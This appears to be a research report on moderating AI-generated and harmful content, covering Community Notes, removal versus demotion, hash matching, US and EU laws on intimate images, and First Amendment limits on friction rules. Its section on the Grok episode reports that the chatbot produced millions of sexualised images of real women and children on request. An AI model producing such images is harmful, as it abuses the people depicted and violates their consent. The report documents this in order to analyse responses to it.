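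These figures imply an overall effect much smaller than the 46% reduction. If all false posts were equally popular, and notes appeared on 10% of them and cut each one's lifetime reposts by 12%, total reposts of false posts would fall by only about 1%. An effect that small would be very hard to detect across a whole platform. Researchers who compared engagement with misleading tweets before and after X introduced the notes found no significant reduction, and suggested that the notes came too late.

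### Have AI-written notes shortened the delay?

AI programs that write notes have probably shortened the delay before a note appears on some posts, and have certainly increased the number of notes. Since September 2025, X has let outsiders run AI programs that propose notes, though human volunteers still decide which ones to publish. A year later, X was publishing 86% more notes a day. If notes covered 10% of false posts before, and the extra notes all went to false posts that would have had none, coverage would rise to nearly 19%.

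X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes published in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed a note for the same post, it was first 60% of the time. This figure doesn't show how much sooner readers saw a note, because volunteers still had to rate it.

AI writers also can't start right away, because X gives them a post only after users have asked for a note or shown doubt in some other way, such as by asking Grok whether the post is true. In the largest feed of such posts, the median post was already about three hours old when it arrived. By that age, a typical tweet has received about four-fifths of its views. But a tenth of the posts reached the feed within nine minutes, and for these an AI writer could make a real difference.

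In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own note-writing program on X between November 2025 and January 2026. The program wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same tweets. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher, but X published only 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes.

The main reason seems to be that AI notes appear later. On tweets with both kinds of note, people had written 66% of the human notes before the AI note appeared. The AI notes therefore collected fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for human notes, and X's formula holds back notes with few ratings. Giving AI writers earlier access to posts would help, but they would then write more notes on posts that don't need one, and volunteers have limited time to rate them. The Community Writer partly addresses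 this by deleting its notes when the first few ratings are poor.

In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and volunteers suggest improvements (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). This could combine a quick first draft with volunteers' knowledge that Grok lacks.

AI-generated fakes may be the hardest case for notes. Li and Bakker's program did best on subjects such as health, where it could cite established sources, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Often, no authoritative source contradicts a new synthetic video. Provenance data could supply the evidence if X kept it on the file and let note writers see it. They could then cite the signed record within minutes instead of looking for visual errors such as a malformed hand.

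## For which harms does removal work better than slowing the spread?

Removal works better for sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material and scam advertisements. Even a few views of these can do serious harm, and a platform can often establish that they are illegal without settling a public dispute over facts. Slowing the spread works better for fakes about a breaking event, which nobody can check quickly, and for mass-produced content that breaks no rule. Platforms usually don't need to remove or slow political satire.

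### Four tests

The first test is how much harm the earliest views do. Suppose a platform demotes a post and its audience falls from 10,000 to 1,000. If every view did equal harm, this would prevent 90% of the harm. If each tenfold increase in audience instead added the same amount of harm, the demotion would prevent only a quarter of it.

The case for removal is stronger when the platform is certain that a post is harmful, because a wrongful deletion deprives the author of the post's whole remaining audience. It is also stronger when the platform can act quickly, because halving a post's reach now works at least as well as removing it one half-life later, when half of its remaining views have already happened. A platform that needs two days to decide should therefore usually slow the post in the meantime.

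Deleting one file achieves little if anyone can upload it again unnoticed. Software can recognise many copies, but blocking them automatically makes sense only if the file is harmful in every context. A journalist debunking a fake video may have to show the same file that deceived people, and a satirical clip becomes a deception when someone reposts it unchanged as news.

| Harm | Damage from the first views | Certainty | Time to decide | Blocking copies | Best first step |
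|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Very high | High once the person shown objects | Minutes to hours after a report | Works for listed images | Remove |
| Child abuse material | Very high | High for known images | Seconds for known images | Works for listed images | Remove |
| Scam advertisements | High for anyone who pays | Fairly high | Possible before the ad runs | Partial, because scammers vary the ads | Reject or remove, and ban the advertiser |
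| Crisis fakes | Usually low | Low at first | Hours or days | Also blocks debunkings | Slow, then label or remove |
| Political satire | Low | Low, because context matters | Often slow | Blocks legitimate uses | Label if realistic |
| Mass-produced content | Almost none | High for the pattern, low for one post | Varies | Little use, because each item is new | Demote the accounts |

### Sexual deepfakes and the Grok episode

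Sexual deepfakes are the strongest case for removal. The main question is whether the person in the picture consented, and that person can answer it, so the platform doesn't have to work out whether the picture is real. An AI label hardly helps, because viewers still see the picture even if they know it is fake.

Such images multiplied quickly on X in January 2026. Its chatbot, Grok, has a public account that users can ask to alter photographs. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Many users had asked it to undress real women and children.

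The New York Times ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that there were just over three million sexualised images in total, including images of men and children. Its sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 overall. Because that count is so small, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

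For comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. The counts aren't directly comparable because the campaign group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, while the forum's videos were explicit. Still, even the lower estimate for Grok is 200,000 images a day.

Demotion would have done little about this, because a picture posted in reply to a woman's own photograph reaches her and her followers even if the platform never recommends it. Reviewing the images one at a time was also impractical. At a minute each, 200,000 images a day would take more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts.

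Restricting the generator did reduce the numbers. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, which led to a significant drop, and the following week it said it would block requests for real people in revealing clothing. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis, although it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

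X did not remove all the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images also stayed available through direct links after X deleted the posts, so anyone who had saved a link could keep sharing it.

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. By mid-October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had made no finding on them (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

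### The Take It Down Act

Before US federal law required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, the grounds for a complaint could strongly affect whether an image was removed. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. They reported half as copyright violations and half as nudity without consent. X removed every image in the copyright group within 25 hours, but none in the other group in more than three weeks. US law already gave platforms a strong reason to act on copyright complaints.

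The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers most public services built around users' posts, and sites that regularly publish this material, according to National Law Review. A request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a good-faith statement that the person did not consent. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation.

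The 48-hour limit does little to reduce how many people see an image when it first spreads. A typical tweet receives practically all its views within 48 hours of being posted, and even an Instagram post, with a half-life of 20 hours, receives 81%. The 48 hours also start only when removal is requested, which may be long after the image was posted. The main benefit of removal, which demotion can't guarantee, is that an employer, a classmate or a stranger searching for the victim's name next year won't find the picture on that platform. A platform could protect victims better by hiding the image as soon as it receives a valid request and using the 48 hours to decide whether to delete it permanently.

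The Act gives platforms a strong reason to delete when in doubt. If leaving an image up carries a 1% chance of the full penalty, the expected cost is about $531, far more than a platform is likely to earn from one post. The law protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith, and it doesn't guarantee the person who posted it a chance to respond. Someone could therefore use false requests to take down a consenting performer's images or a news photograph that contains nudity. The signature requirement makes false requests riskier for the sender, but a platform may not be able to verify a stranger's identity in two days.

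Early enforcement has consisted mainly of warnings. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the platform duty, sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, before opening a complaints website on the first day (FTC, 2026). It then warned 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, to comply immediately (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*, 2026). Those letters did not include a formal finding. By mid-June, federal prosecutors in New York had announced the arrest of two people for violating the Act.

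The FTC was still asking victims for complaints in late September (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). None of this shows how often platforms meet the deadline. Researchers could measure that by repeating the 2024 audit, again with invented people.

### How hash matching works, and what it misses

The American duty to remove "known identical copies" raises a technical problem, because even a slight crop turns a picture into a different file. Changing a single pixel completely changes the file's cryptographic hash. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar after small changes to the picture.

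A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to a grey grid nine squares wide and eight high. For each pair of neighbouring squares in a row, it records a 1 if the left one is brighter and a 0 if not, producing a 64-digit fingerprint. Compressing the picture or changing its overall brightness usually flips only a few digits. The platform compares the fingerprint with each one on its list and treats the picture as a match if few enough digits differ.

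A looser cut-off catches more altered copies but produces more false matches. Suppose a platform compares 100 million uploads a day with a list of one million fingerprints, and unrelated pictures agree on each digit half the time by chance. Allowing up to six differences would produce about 450 false matches a day, while allowing ten would produce about a million. Longer fingerprints make chance matches much rarer, though real pictures resemble one another more than random digits do. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) therefore addresses how many matches people should check.

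StopNCII.org, the leading list for adults' intimate images, lets people create a fingerprint of an image on their own phone or computer, so they never have to send anyone the picture. Participating platforms can then block the image before it appears. But the victim has to know the image exists and have a copy of it.

Hash matching misses a newly generated image because its fingerprint isn't on any list. If someone generates 50 different pictures of the same woman, each has a new fingerprint, and she would need to find and list them all. Two edits of one photograph might match if most of the background stays the same, but a change of pose or setting prevents a match. When Grok posted its images in January, hash matching could have stopped people from reposting the listed ones, but it couldn't have stopped Grok from posting them in the first place.

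A classifier can check new pictures for nudity, but it can't determine whether the person shown consented. It is therefore better used to send pictures for review than to delete them, except on services that ban all nudity.

In its *Statement* (2026), published in May, the British regulator Ofcom decided to recommend hash matching for intimate images on certain services. It had brought the decision forward because the problem was urgent. Platforms had until 30 September 2026 to have the technology in place or prove that they curbed the spread by equally effective means (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on 9 September.

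The British rule goes further than the American one on copies, because Ofcom expects hash matching to catch "the same or similar versions" of an image. The matching also happens at upload, before anyone can view the image on that platform. Its benefit depends on how much of the abuse reuses existing images, and that share may fall as new ones become easier to generate. Britain is also introducing a 48-hour removal duty, and Ofcom plans to consult on corresponding changes to its codes by the end of 2026.

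### Banning the tools

Because content can be removed only after it has been generated, lawmakers have begun to ban the tools that generate it. An EU ban on "nudification" systems took effect on 2 December 2026. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

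*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban, which covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person engaged in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if such output is the system's purpose, or if the output is reasonably foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

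A general-purpose chatbot such as Grok can therefore fall under the ban. But many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis, and these may not count as showing intimate parts. The US Act also focuses on nudity and sexual conduct. Much of what caused the outcry in January could therefore fall outside both laws, unless it depicts a child or breaks some other rule.

On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification websites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the maximum fine may deter small operators less than it first appears. The limit is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower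 for small ones. A small operator with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk at most €70,000.

The European Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent nudification apps from spreading through app stores, search results and social media. Limiting the spread of these apps reduces the reach of the tool instead of the image. It could work fairly well against casual users, such as teenagers who would download an app they came across but wouldn't look for a foreign website.

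Such bans can be too broad. In July 2026 xAI, Grok's developer, sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps but argues that the law is drafted so broadly that it is unconstitutional.

### Child abuse material, scams and crisis fakes

Child abuse material passes the same tests as sexual deepfakes, and more clearly, because consent is irrelevant. Hash matching also works better for this material because specialist organisations have spent years building lists of confirmed images. In November 2026 Ofcom extended its hash-matching rules to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

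New images are harder to judge, and mistakes about them can be severe. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Hill, The New York Times, 2022) reports that Google software designed to recognise previously unlisted images flagged a father's pictures as abuse. Google closed his account and did not restore it even after the police cleared him. Removing an unlisted image at once may still be right, but a person should look at the context before the company closes the account.

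Reducing the reach of scam advertisements can leave the scammer's profits intact. Suppose an advertisement costs $10 per 1,000 views, and one viewer in 10,000 loses $2,000. The scammer then pays $100 for each victim. If the platform halves the advertisement's reach, the scammer pays half as much and can spend the rest on another one. If the platform instead bans the advertiser, and a replacement account costs $500, the scammer loses money, on average, on accounts that close before about 2,600 views. It is best to act before anyone sees the advertisement, which platforms can do by reviewing advertisements before running them and asking advertisers for proof of identity. If a well-known doctor appears to be selling a miracle cure, calling the doctor may be enough to check whether the advertisement is real.

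An hour after a suspected fake video of an explosion appears, there may be nobody who can confirm whether it is real. The platform can slow its spread, then label it, remove it or lift the limits as evidence arrives. But some crisis fakes are easy to check. If a video shows a mayor ordering an evacuation, the mayor's office can deny it within minutes, and the platform should then remove it. A rumour that could send a mob to someone's house may also justify removal on weaker evidence.

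### What takedowns and account bans achieve

A takedown prevents most exposure only if it comes early, which it often doesn't. Banning the account also stops its future posts. *Post-January 6th Deplatforming Reduced the Reach of Misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) examined Twitter's suspension of about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. Misinformation fell among the banned users and among people who had followed them. The researchers couldn't determine how much of the fall the bans caused, because the attack itself changed what people posted. Some other accounts that spread misinformation also left Twitter. Under Musk, the company has since restored many suspended accounts.

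Banning a community can change the behaviour of members who stay on the platform. After Reddit closed two hateful forums in 2015, unusually many of their users stopped posting on the site. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues found in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017) that those who remained used at least 80% less hate speech.

Some banned users move elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two Reddit communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but one, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. Migration is therefore strongest as an objection to banning political groups. A victim of a sexual deepfake is better off if the picture moves from a large platform to an obscure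 site, provided that nobody she knows uses the site.

Removal can also draw attention to a post. After Twitter blocked links to the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop, shares of the story nearly doubled, according to figures from the analytics firm Zignal Labs that MIT Technology Review published in October 2020. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, since the story was only hours old. Such backlash is likely when a platform removes a well-known publisher's political story, but much less likely when it removes a nude picture of a private person, because few people will campaign openly to see it.

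Wrongful removals are common enough to matter. In January 2025 Meta's Joel Kaplan wrote that the company had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of these actions may have been mistakes. At one million removals a day, that would be 100,000 to 200,000 errors daily. Meta used this estimate to justify relaxing its rules, and the estimate doesn't break the errors down by type of harm.

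### Comparing removal with reduced reach directly

No platform seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned harmful posts of the same kind to removal or demotion and then counted how many people saw them. For illegal images, such a test would be indefensible because it would leave half of them online.

The closest study is probably *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023), in which Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West examined 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software scored comments and deleted or hid those above certain thresholds. The researchers estimated the effect of each action by comparing comments just above and just below a threshold. In threads of up to 20 comments, deletion reduced later rule-breaking, even by other participants. Hiding had small effects that might have been due to chance. But the study measured later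 behavior, not how many people either action kept from seeing a comment.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared both measures on the same stories, but only in a simulation. The difference they found was fairly small and depends on their model's strong response to virality.

Comparing separate field results can easily mislead. Facebook's 80% figure for demotion counts only future views, while the 21.2% that its removals prevented in early 2021 is a share of the posts' total engagement. If Facebook had instead demoted those posts at the same moment, and their later engagement had fallen by 80%, it would have prevented about 17% of their total engagement, only four percentage points less than removal did. Most of the damage would already have been done in either case. Platforms also tend to remove worse posts than they demote, so differences in results may come from the posts rather than the tools.

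Indirect evidence is therefore enough to show that timing matters a great deal, and that late removal and late demotion achieve similarly little for fast-moving posts. It can't provide a reliable ratio of their effects, and audience figures don't measure how much it matters to a victim to know that a picture is gone.

### Weighing the mistakes

A wrongful demotion is milder than a wrongful removal, but it can last much longer because the author may never notice it. If an undetected demotion halves the reach of an author's next 100 posts, the author loses the audience of 50 posts. An author who successfully appeals a wrongful removal might lose most of the audience for one post.

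The choice also depends on how much extra harm removal prevents. Let p be the probability that a post is harmful, B the extra harm that removal would prevent compared with demotion if the post is harmful, and C the extra harm that removal would do if the post is legitimate. Removal is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, that is, when p is greater than C/(B + C).

For a sexual image, B might be 65 on some scale of harm and C only 6, in which case the platform should remove the picture if it is more than about 8% sure that the complaint is valid. For a political clip that might be satire, B might be 2 and C 30, so the platform would need to be about 94% sure. For a fake about a crisis, slowing its spread immediately may prevent more harm than removing it two days later. In that case B is negative, so waiting to remove the post is the worse choice even if the platform is certain that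 the complaint is valid.

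## What could a US law require without regulating speech by its content?

A US law could probably require platforms to preserve and display provenance data. It might also be able to cap forwarding, provided the cap treated every message alike. It almost certainly could not order platforms to demote AI-generated falsehoods. Whether it could delay fast-spreading posts or require platforms to publish reach data depends on how legislators write those provisions. No US court appears to have ruled on a mandatory forwarding cap or circuit breaker, so any forecast must rest on cases about other kinds of law.

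The First Amendment restricts the government, so platforms are free to choose to cap, demote or delete posts. A law that orders them to do so can burden users who want to share a post, people who want to see it and, if the platform's choices count as speech, the platform itself.

### Three tests

Courts first ask whether a law depends on the speech's content. If it does, they apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that nothing less restrictive would work. Content-neutral rules about the time, place or manner of speech face intermediate scrutiny, under which they must serve a significant interest, not burden substantially more speech than necessary, and leave people ample other ways to communicate.

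The level of scrutiny a court applies usually determines whether a law survives. Frischmann and Benesch quote the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick, who observed that almost all laws fail strict scrutiny and almost all pass intermediate scrutiny.

In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a New York City rule that made concert performers use the city's sound system and technician. The rule controlled volume regardless of what music was played, and the city did not have to prove that it had chosen the least intrusive way to do so.

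*Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) made it harder to show that a law is content-neutral. An Arizona town had restricted signs giving directions to church services more tightly than political signs. The Court held that this was content-based even if the town had nothing against the church. By the same reasoning, a forwarding cap that covered only posts about elections would face strict scrutiny even if it treated every party alike. In a 2022 case about billboards in Austin, the Court softened *Reed* slightly by accepting that a rule can be neutral even if an official has to read a sign to apply it. A neutrally worded law can still fail if its purpose is to suppress a message.

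Courts apply a looser test to some laws that make businesses disclose facts. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and is not unduly burdensome. Courts disagree about how far the test extends beyond advertising. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

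### Friction as a rule about time, place and manner

Frischmann and Benesch argue that much mandatory friction would resemble a ban on using megaphones at night. They think most disputes over such rules have really been about reach, because people can usually speak without disturbing anyone until they try to reach a larger audience. Online, "time" can mean how long an action takes, and "manner" can include forwarding and reposting.

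Their most practical example is a legal version of WhatsApp's forwarding cap, triggered by the number of forwards, not by what a message says. The law would leave open alternative channels for sending the message. Mandatory alerts before sharing could also be content-neutral if they appeared on every post or at random, but not if they appeared only on certain kinds of content.

They also propose extreme rules to find the limits of the idea. One would delay all international internet traffic by five seconds, and another would delay messages between strangers but not between close friends. They concede that a government might struggle to explain why it chose five seconds instead of two.

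The law's purpose is a harder problem. Frischmann and Benesch count reducing false information among the government's substantial interests, but that interest concerns what messages say. If a legislature said a cap was meant to stop lies, opponents could argue for strict scrutiny. The legislature would be safer justifying the cap by harms that come from volume, such as spam and automated flooding, and producing evidence that the cap reduces them.

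In 2022 Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced a bill along these lines, the Social Media NUDGE Act. It would have funded research into "content-agnostic" measures, such as screen-time alerts and prompts before sharing, and the Federal Trade Commission would then have written rules based on the results. The bill expired without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2023.

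Doing the research first would have helped the government defend the rules by giving it evidence of what each measure achieved. Frischmann and Benesch acknowledge, however, that Ellen Goodman, who had herself proposed interrupting viral posts, doubted that such mandates would survive a First Amendment challenge.

### A volume limit for individual posts

In *Reclaiming the Marketplace of Ideas from the Digital Cauldron of Illicit Loves*, Tam (2025) proposes limiting how much engagement any one post can receive, regardless of its subject or truth. People could discuss the Super Bowl as much as they liked, but no single post could dominate the discussion.

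Tam's main example is a video that the activist James O'Keefe posted on Twitter two days after the 2020 election, alleging that a Pennsylvania postmaster had ordered staff to backdate ballots. More than 81,000 users interacted with O'Keefe's posts, producing over 122,000 tweets, and almost all the discussion on Twitter came from people retweeting his account. O'Keefe later withdrew the claim. Tam argues that a story with so much volume from a single source deserves suspicion, and that real news will also travel through other outlets.

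The proposal is neutral on its face, but it would restrict a lot of harmless speech. Lionel Messi's post after Argentina won the 2022 World Cup received over 75 million likes. A limit of one million likes, for example, would have stopped it at about 1.3% of that total. Tam replies that celebrities have plenty of other ways to reach people. That is true of Messi, but an unknown witness with a phone has far fewer. Tam thinks footage such as the video of George Floyd's death should spread through several news organisations, but journalists often find such footage because it has already gone viral.

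Tam recognises that users could get around the limit by posting slightly different versions. To group reworded versions, software would have to compare what they mean, which would make the limit harder to defend as content-neutral.

### When a feed counts as the platform's own speech

The main objection to all these proposals comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how large platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that when Facebook or YouTube decides what to exclude, label or demote in its main feed, it makes expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does. It added that a government cannot override those choices merely to create a better balance of views.

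Tam says a volume limit would protect national security, personal autonomy and users' mental health, and make public debate more diverse and robust. Under *Moody*, that last aim could make the law harder to defend in court.

The Court left open whether the same protection covers a feed that only shows people what their past behaviour suggests they want. The main test of that question is now California's SB 976, a 2024 law on "addictive" feeds. It bars platforms from showing minors feeds that select posts using information about the user or the user's device, unless a parent consents. NetChoice (2025), a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X, argued that such feeds are protected because they reflect websites' editorial discretion.

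In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, largely rejected NetChoice's request to block the law. Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive if it carries out human editorial directions, and probably is not if it responds only to user behavior. Each platform would have to show how its own feed worked.

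The court reached opposite conclusions about two other parts of SB 976, and both matter for friction:

| Default setting for minors | Test | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the number of likes and shares on a post | Strict scrutiny, because the law forbids a particular message | Blocked |
| Show a minor's posts only to connected users | Intermediate scrutiny, because the limit applies whatever the posts say | Allowed |

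The second rule directly reduces reach, and it survived even though the court thought it imperfectly tailored. But it protects minors, and their parents can switch it off, so a similar limit on adults would be harder to justify. The first rule failed partly because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. Laws often fail strict scrutiny this way because a government can nearly always try education or a voluntary measure first.

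Google, Meta and TikTok then brought their own cases, with evidence about their feeds. In August 2026, Davila denied their motions for a preliminary injunction, ruling that they had not shown their personalised feeds to be expressive (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The companies said that the feeds conveyed a message like "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that a platform recommends cat videos because its software predicts that a particular person will watch them, not because its managers think cats are good.

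Davila distinguished this from content moderation, in which people at the company decide that some material is bad. In his view, laws that interfere with a platform's power to exclude, label or demote material it dislikes raise serious First Amendment concerns. If other courts agree, a law limiting automatic amplification would be much easier to defend than one specifying which posts platforms must demote.

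The distinction is harder to draw in practice because a feed may combine predictions about the user with penalties for disfavoured posts in a single score, using weights chosen by people at the company. Davila answered that a platform can stop using personal data and still apply its penalties. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, called the ruling a blow to platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently.

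Davila's order is preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could change the result. Later in August he refused to suspend enforcement during the companies' appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block the law (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026).

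*Moody* has also made it harder to block a whole law before it takes effect, because a challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its valid ones. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court largely lifted an injunction against California's design code for children's online services and criticised NetChoice for not providing the necessary analysis. EPIC is a privacy group that had supported California in the SB 976 litigation. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reports that the revived provisions include a duty to estimate children's ages. A friction law might therefore operate for years while companies challenged its effect on their own services.

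### How five possible duties would fare

| Duty | Test most likely to apply | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Cap forwarding of all messages | Intermediate scrutiny | Could survive with good evidence |
| Delay all posts above a speed threshold | Intermediate scrutiny | A short automatic delay might survive, but a pause for review probably would not |
| Demote AI-generated falsehoods | Strict scrutiny | Almost certain to fail |
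| Preserve and display provenance data | Intermediate scrutiny for preserving it, *Zauderer* for displaying it | Would probably survive |
| Publish reach data and run experiments | *Zauderer* for plain figures, intermediate scrutiny for neutral experiments | Uncertain, and worse if the law requires contested categories |

### A cap on forwarding

A forwarding cap on all messages is the friction rule most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, because it applies regardless of what people write. A private messaging app usually has no ranked feed through which to express an editorial view, so users' own speech rights matter more here than the platform's rights under *Moody*. Users could still forward a message several times or copy it into a new one, which leaves them other ways to share it but also makes the cap less effective.

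That creates a problem for the government, which has to show that the law does some good. *Fact and Friction*, a legal and technical analysis of WhatsApp's limits, confirmed many of the company's claims about how they worked but found many ways to evade the limits. WhatsApp's reported 70% fall in highly forwarded messages would be useful evidence, but the company never showed how much of that fall was in harmful messages. The government would also have to explain why a milder measure, such as a prompt, would not be enough.

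Exemptions could undermine the law's neutrality. Exempting messages about floods or earthquakes would make the cap depend on a message's subject. Exempting accounts run by emergency services would be safer, because a rule that favours certain speakers triggers strict scrutiny only if it reflects a preference for what they say. But a court might suspect such a preference if the legislature exempted established newspapers and not independent journalists.

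### A delay above a speed threshold

A rule that delayed every post above a certain number of shares per hour would also be content-neutral on its face. It would be harder to defend than a forwarding cap because it would delay the posts that most people want to see at the time, including breaking news and political protest. In the earlier example of a circuit breaker that responds only to speed, 96% of the paused posts were legitimate, and opponents would use a figure like that to argue that the law burdens far more speech than necessary.

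If the law required someone to check each post before releasing it, the outcome would depend on what the post said. A fixed delay that ended automatically would avoid this problem. The delay could be fairly short, because it would apply again at each round of sharing. The post in the earlier example, with an R of 1.5 and half-hour rounds of sharing, reaches about a million new viewers per round after 34 rounds. If the law delayed each share by ten minutes from the 23rd round onwards, when the post was reaching about 11,000 new viewers per round, it would reach a million new viewers per round nearly two hours later, though no user would wait more than ten minutes to share it.

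That might be enough time for officials to deny a false claim. But if most of the audience came from recommendations, the law would have to slow those too, and platforms would argue that it was interfering with their own speech. Davila's reasoning would help the government answer them if the feed only predicted what users wanted, though an appeals court might reject that reasoning.

### Demotion of AI-generated falsehoods

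A law ordering platforms to demote AI-generated falsehoods would require someone to decide what is false, so it would be content-based. It would also dictate how platforms rank posts. In a 2012 case about a man who lied about receiving a military medal, the Supreme Court held that false statements do not lose constitutional protection simply because they are false. The law can still punish fraud and defamation because of the specific harms they cause.

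California's election-deepfake laws show how such a rule would probably fare. In September 2024 the state enacted AB 2839, which restricted the distribution of deceptive AI-made or altered election content, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with a synthetic version of Kamala Harris's voice, sued, as did X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

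In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839. He accepted that California had a valid interest in protecting elections, but found that the law restricted too much speech and that people could answer deceptive videos with speech of their own. AB 2839 allowed parody only with a label, and Kohls objected that the required text would have filled his screen. In August 2025 Mendez struck the law down under the First Amendment.

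That same month, Mendez held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act barred all of AB 2655, so he did not need to decide the First Amendment question. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. AB 2655 would have made platforms legally responsible for failing to remove or label their users' posts.

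State friction laws could face the same objection. A platform might argue that a forwarding cap or a delay penalises it for publishing users' messages. The state would reply that the law regulates the service's design, regardless of what the messages say. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. Their claim concerned Snap's design and did not depend on Snap publishing anyone's message. A rule about sharing is closer to publishing than a speed filter is, so a state could not be sure of winning.

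State attorneys general, school districts and others have brought design claims against Meta. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that it could not hear Meta's appeal before the trial court finished the case, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). How Section 230 applies to those claims therefore remains open.

Platforms also take a risk when they describe recommendations as their own speech, because Section 230 protects them only for what other people say. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression. The court allowed a mother to pursue claims over a dangerous challenge that TikTok had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter. If other courts follow that decision, a platform that wins on the First Amendment could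 lose its Section 230 protection.

Courts might uphold a much narrower rule. The Supreme Court has indicated that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures, such as a false polling date. The Take It Down Act is also narrow, covering intimate images published without consent. Both categories are far narrower than AI-generated falsehoods in general.

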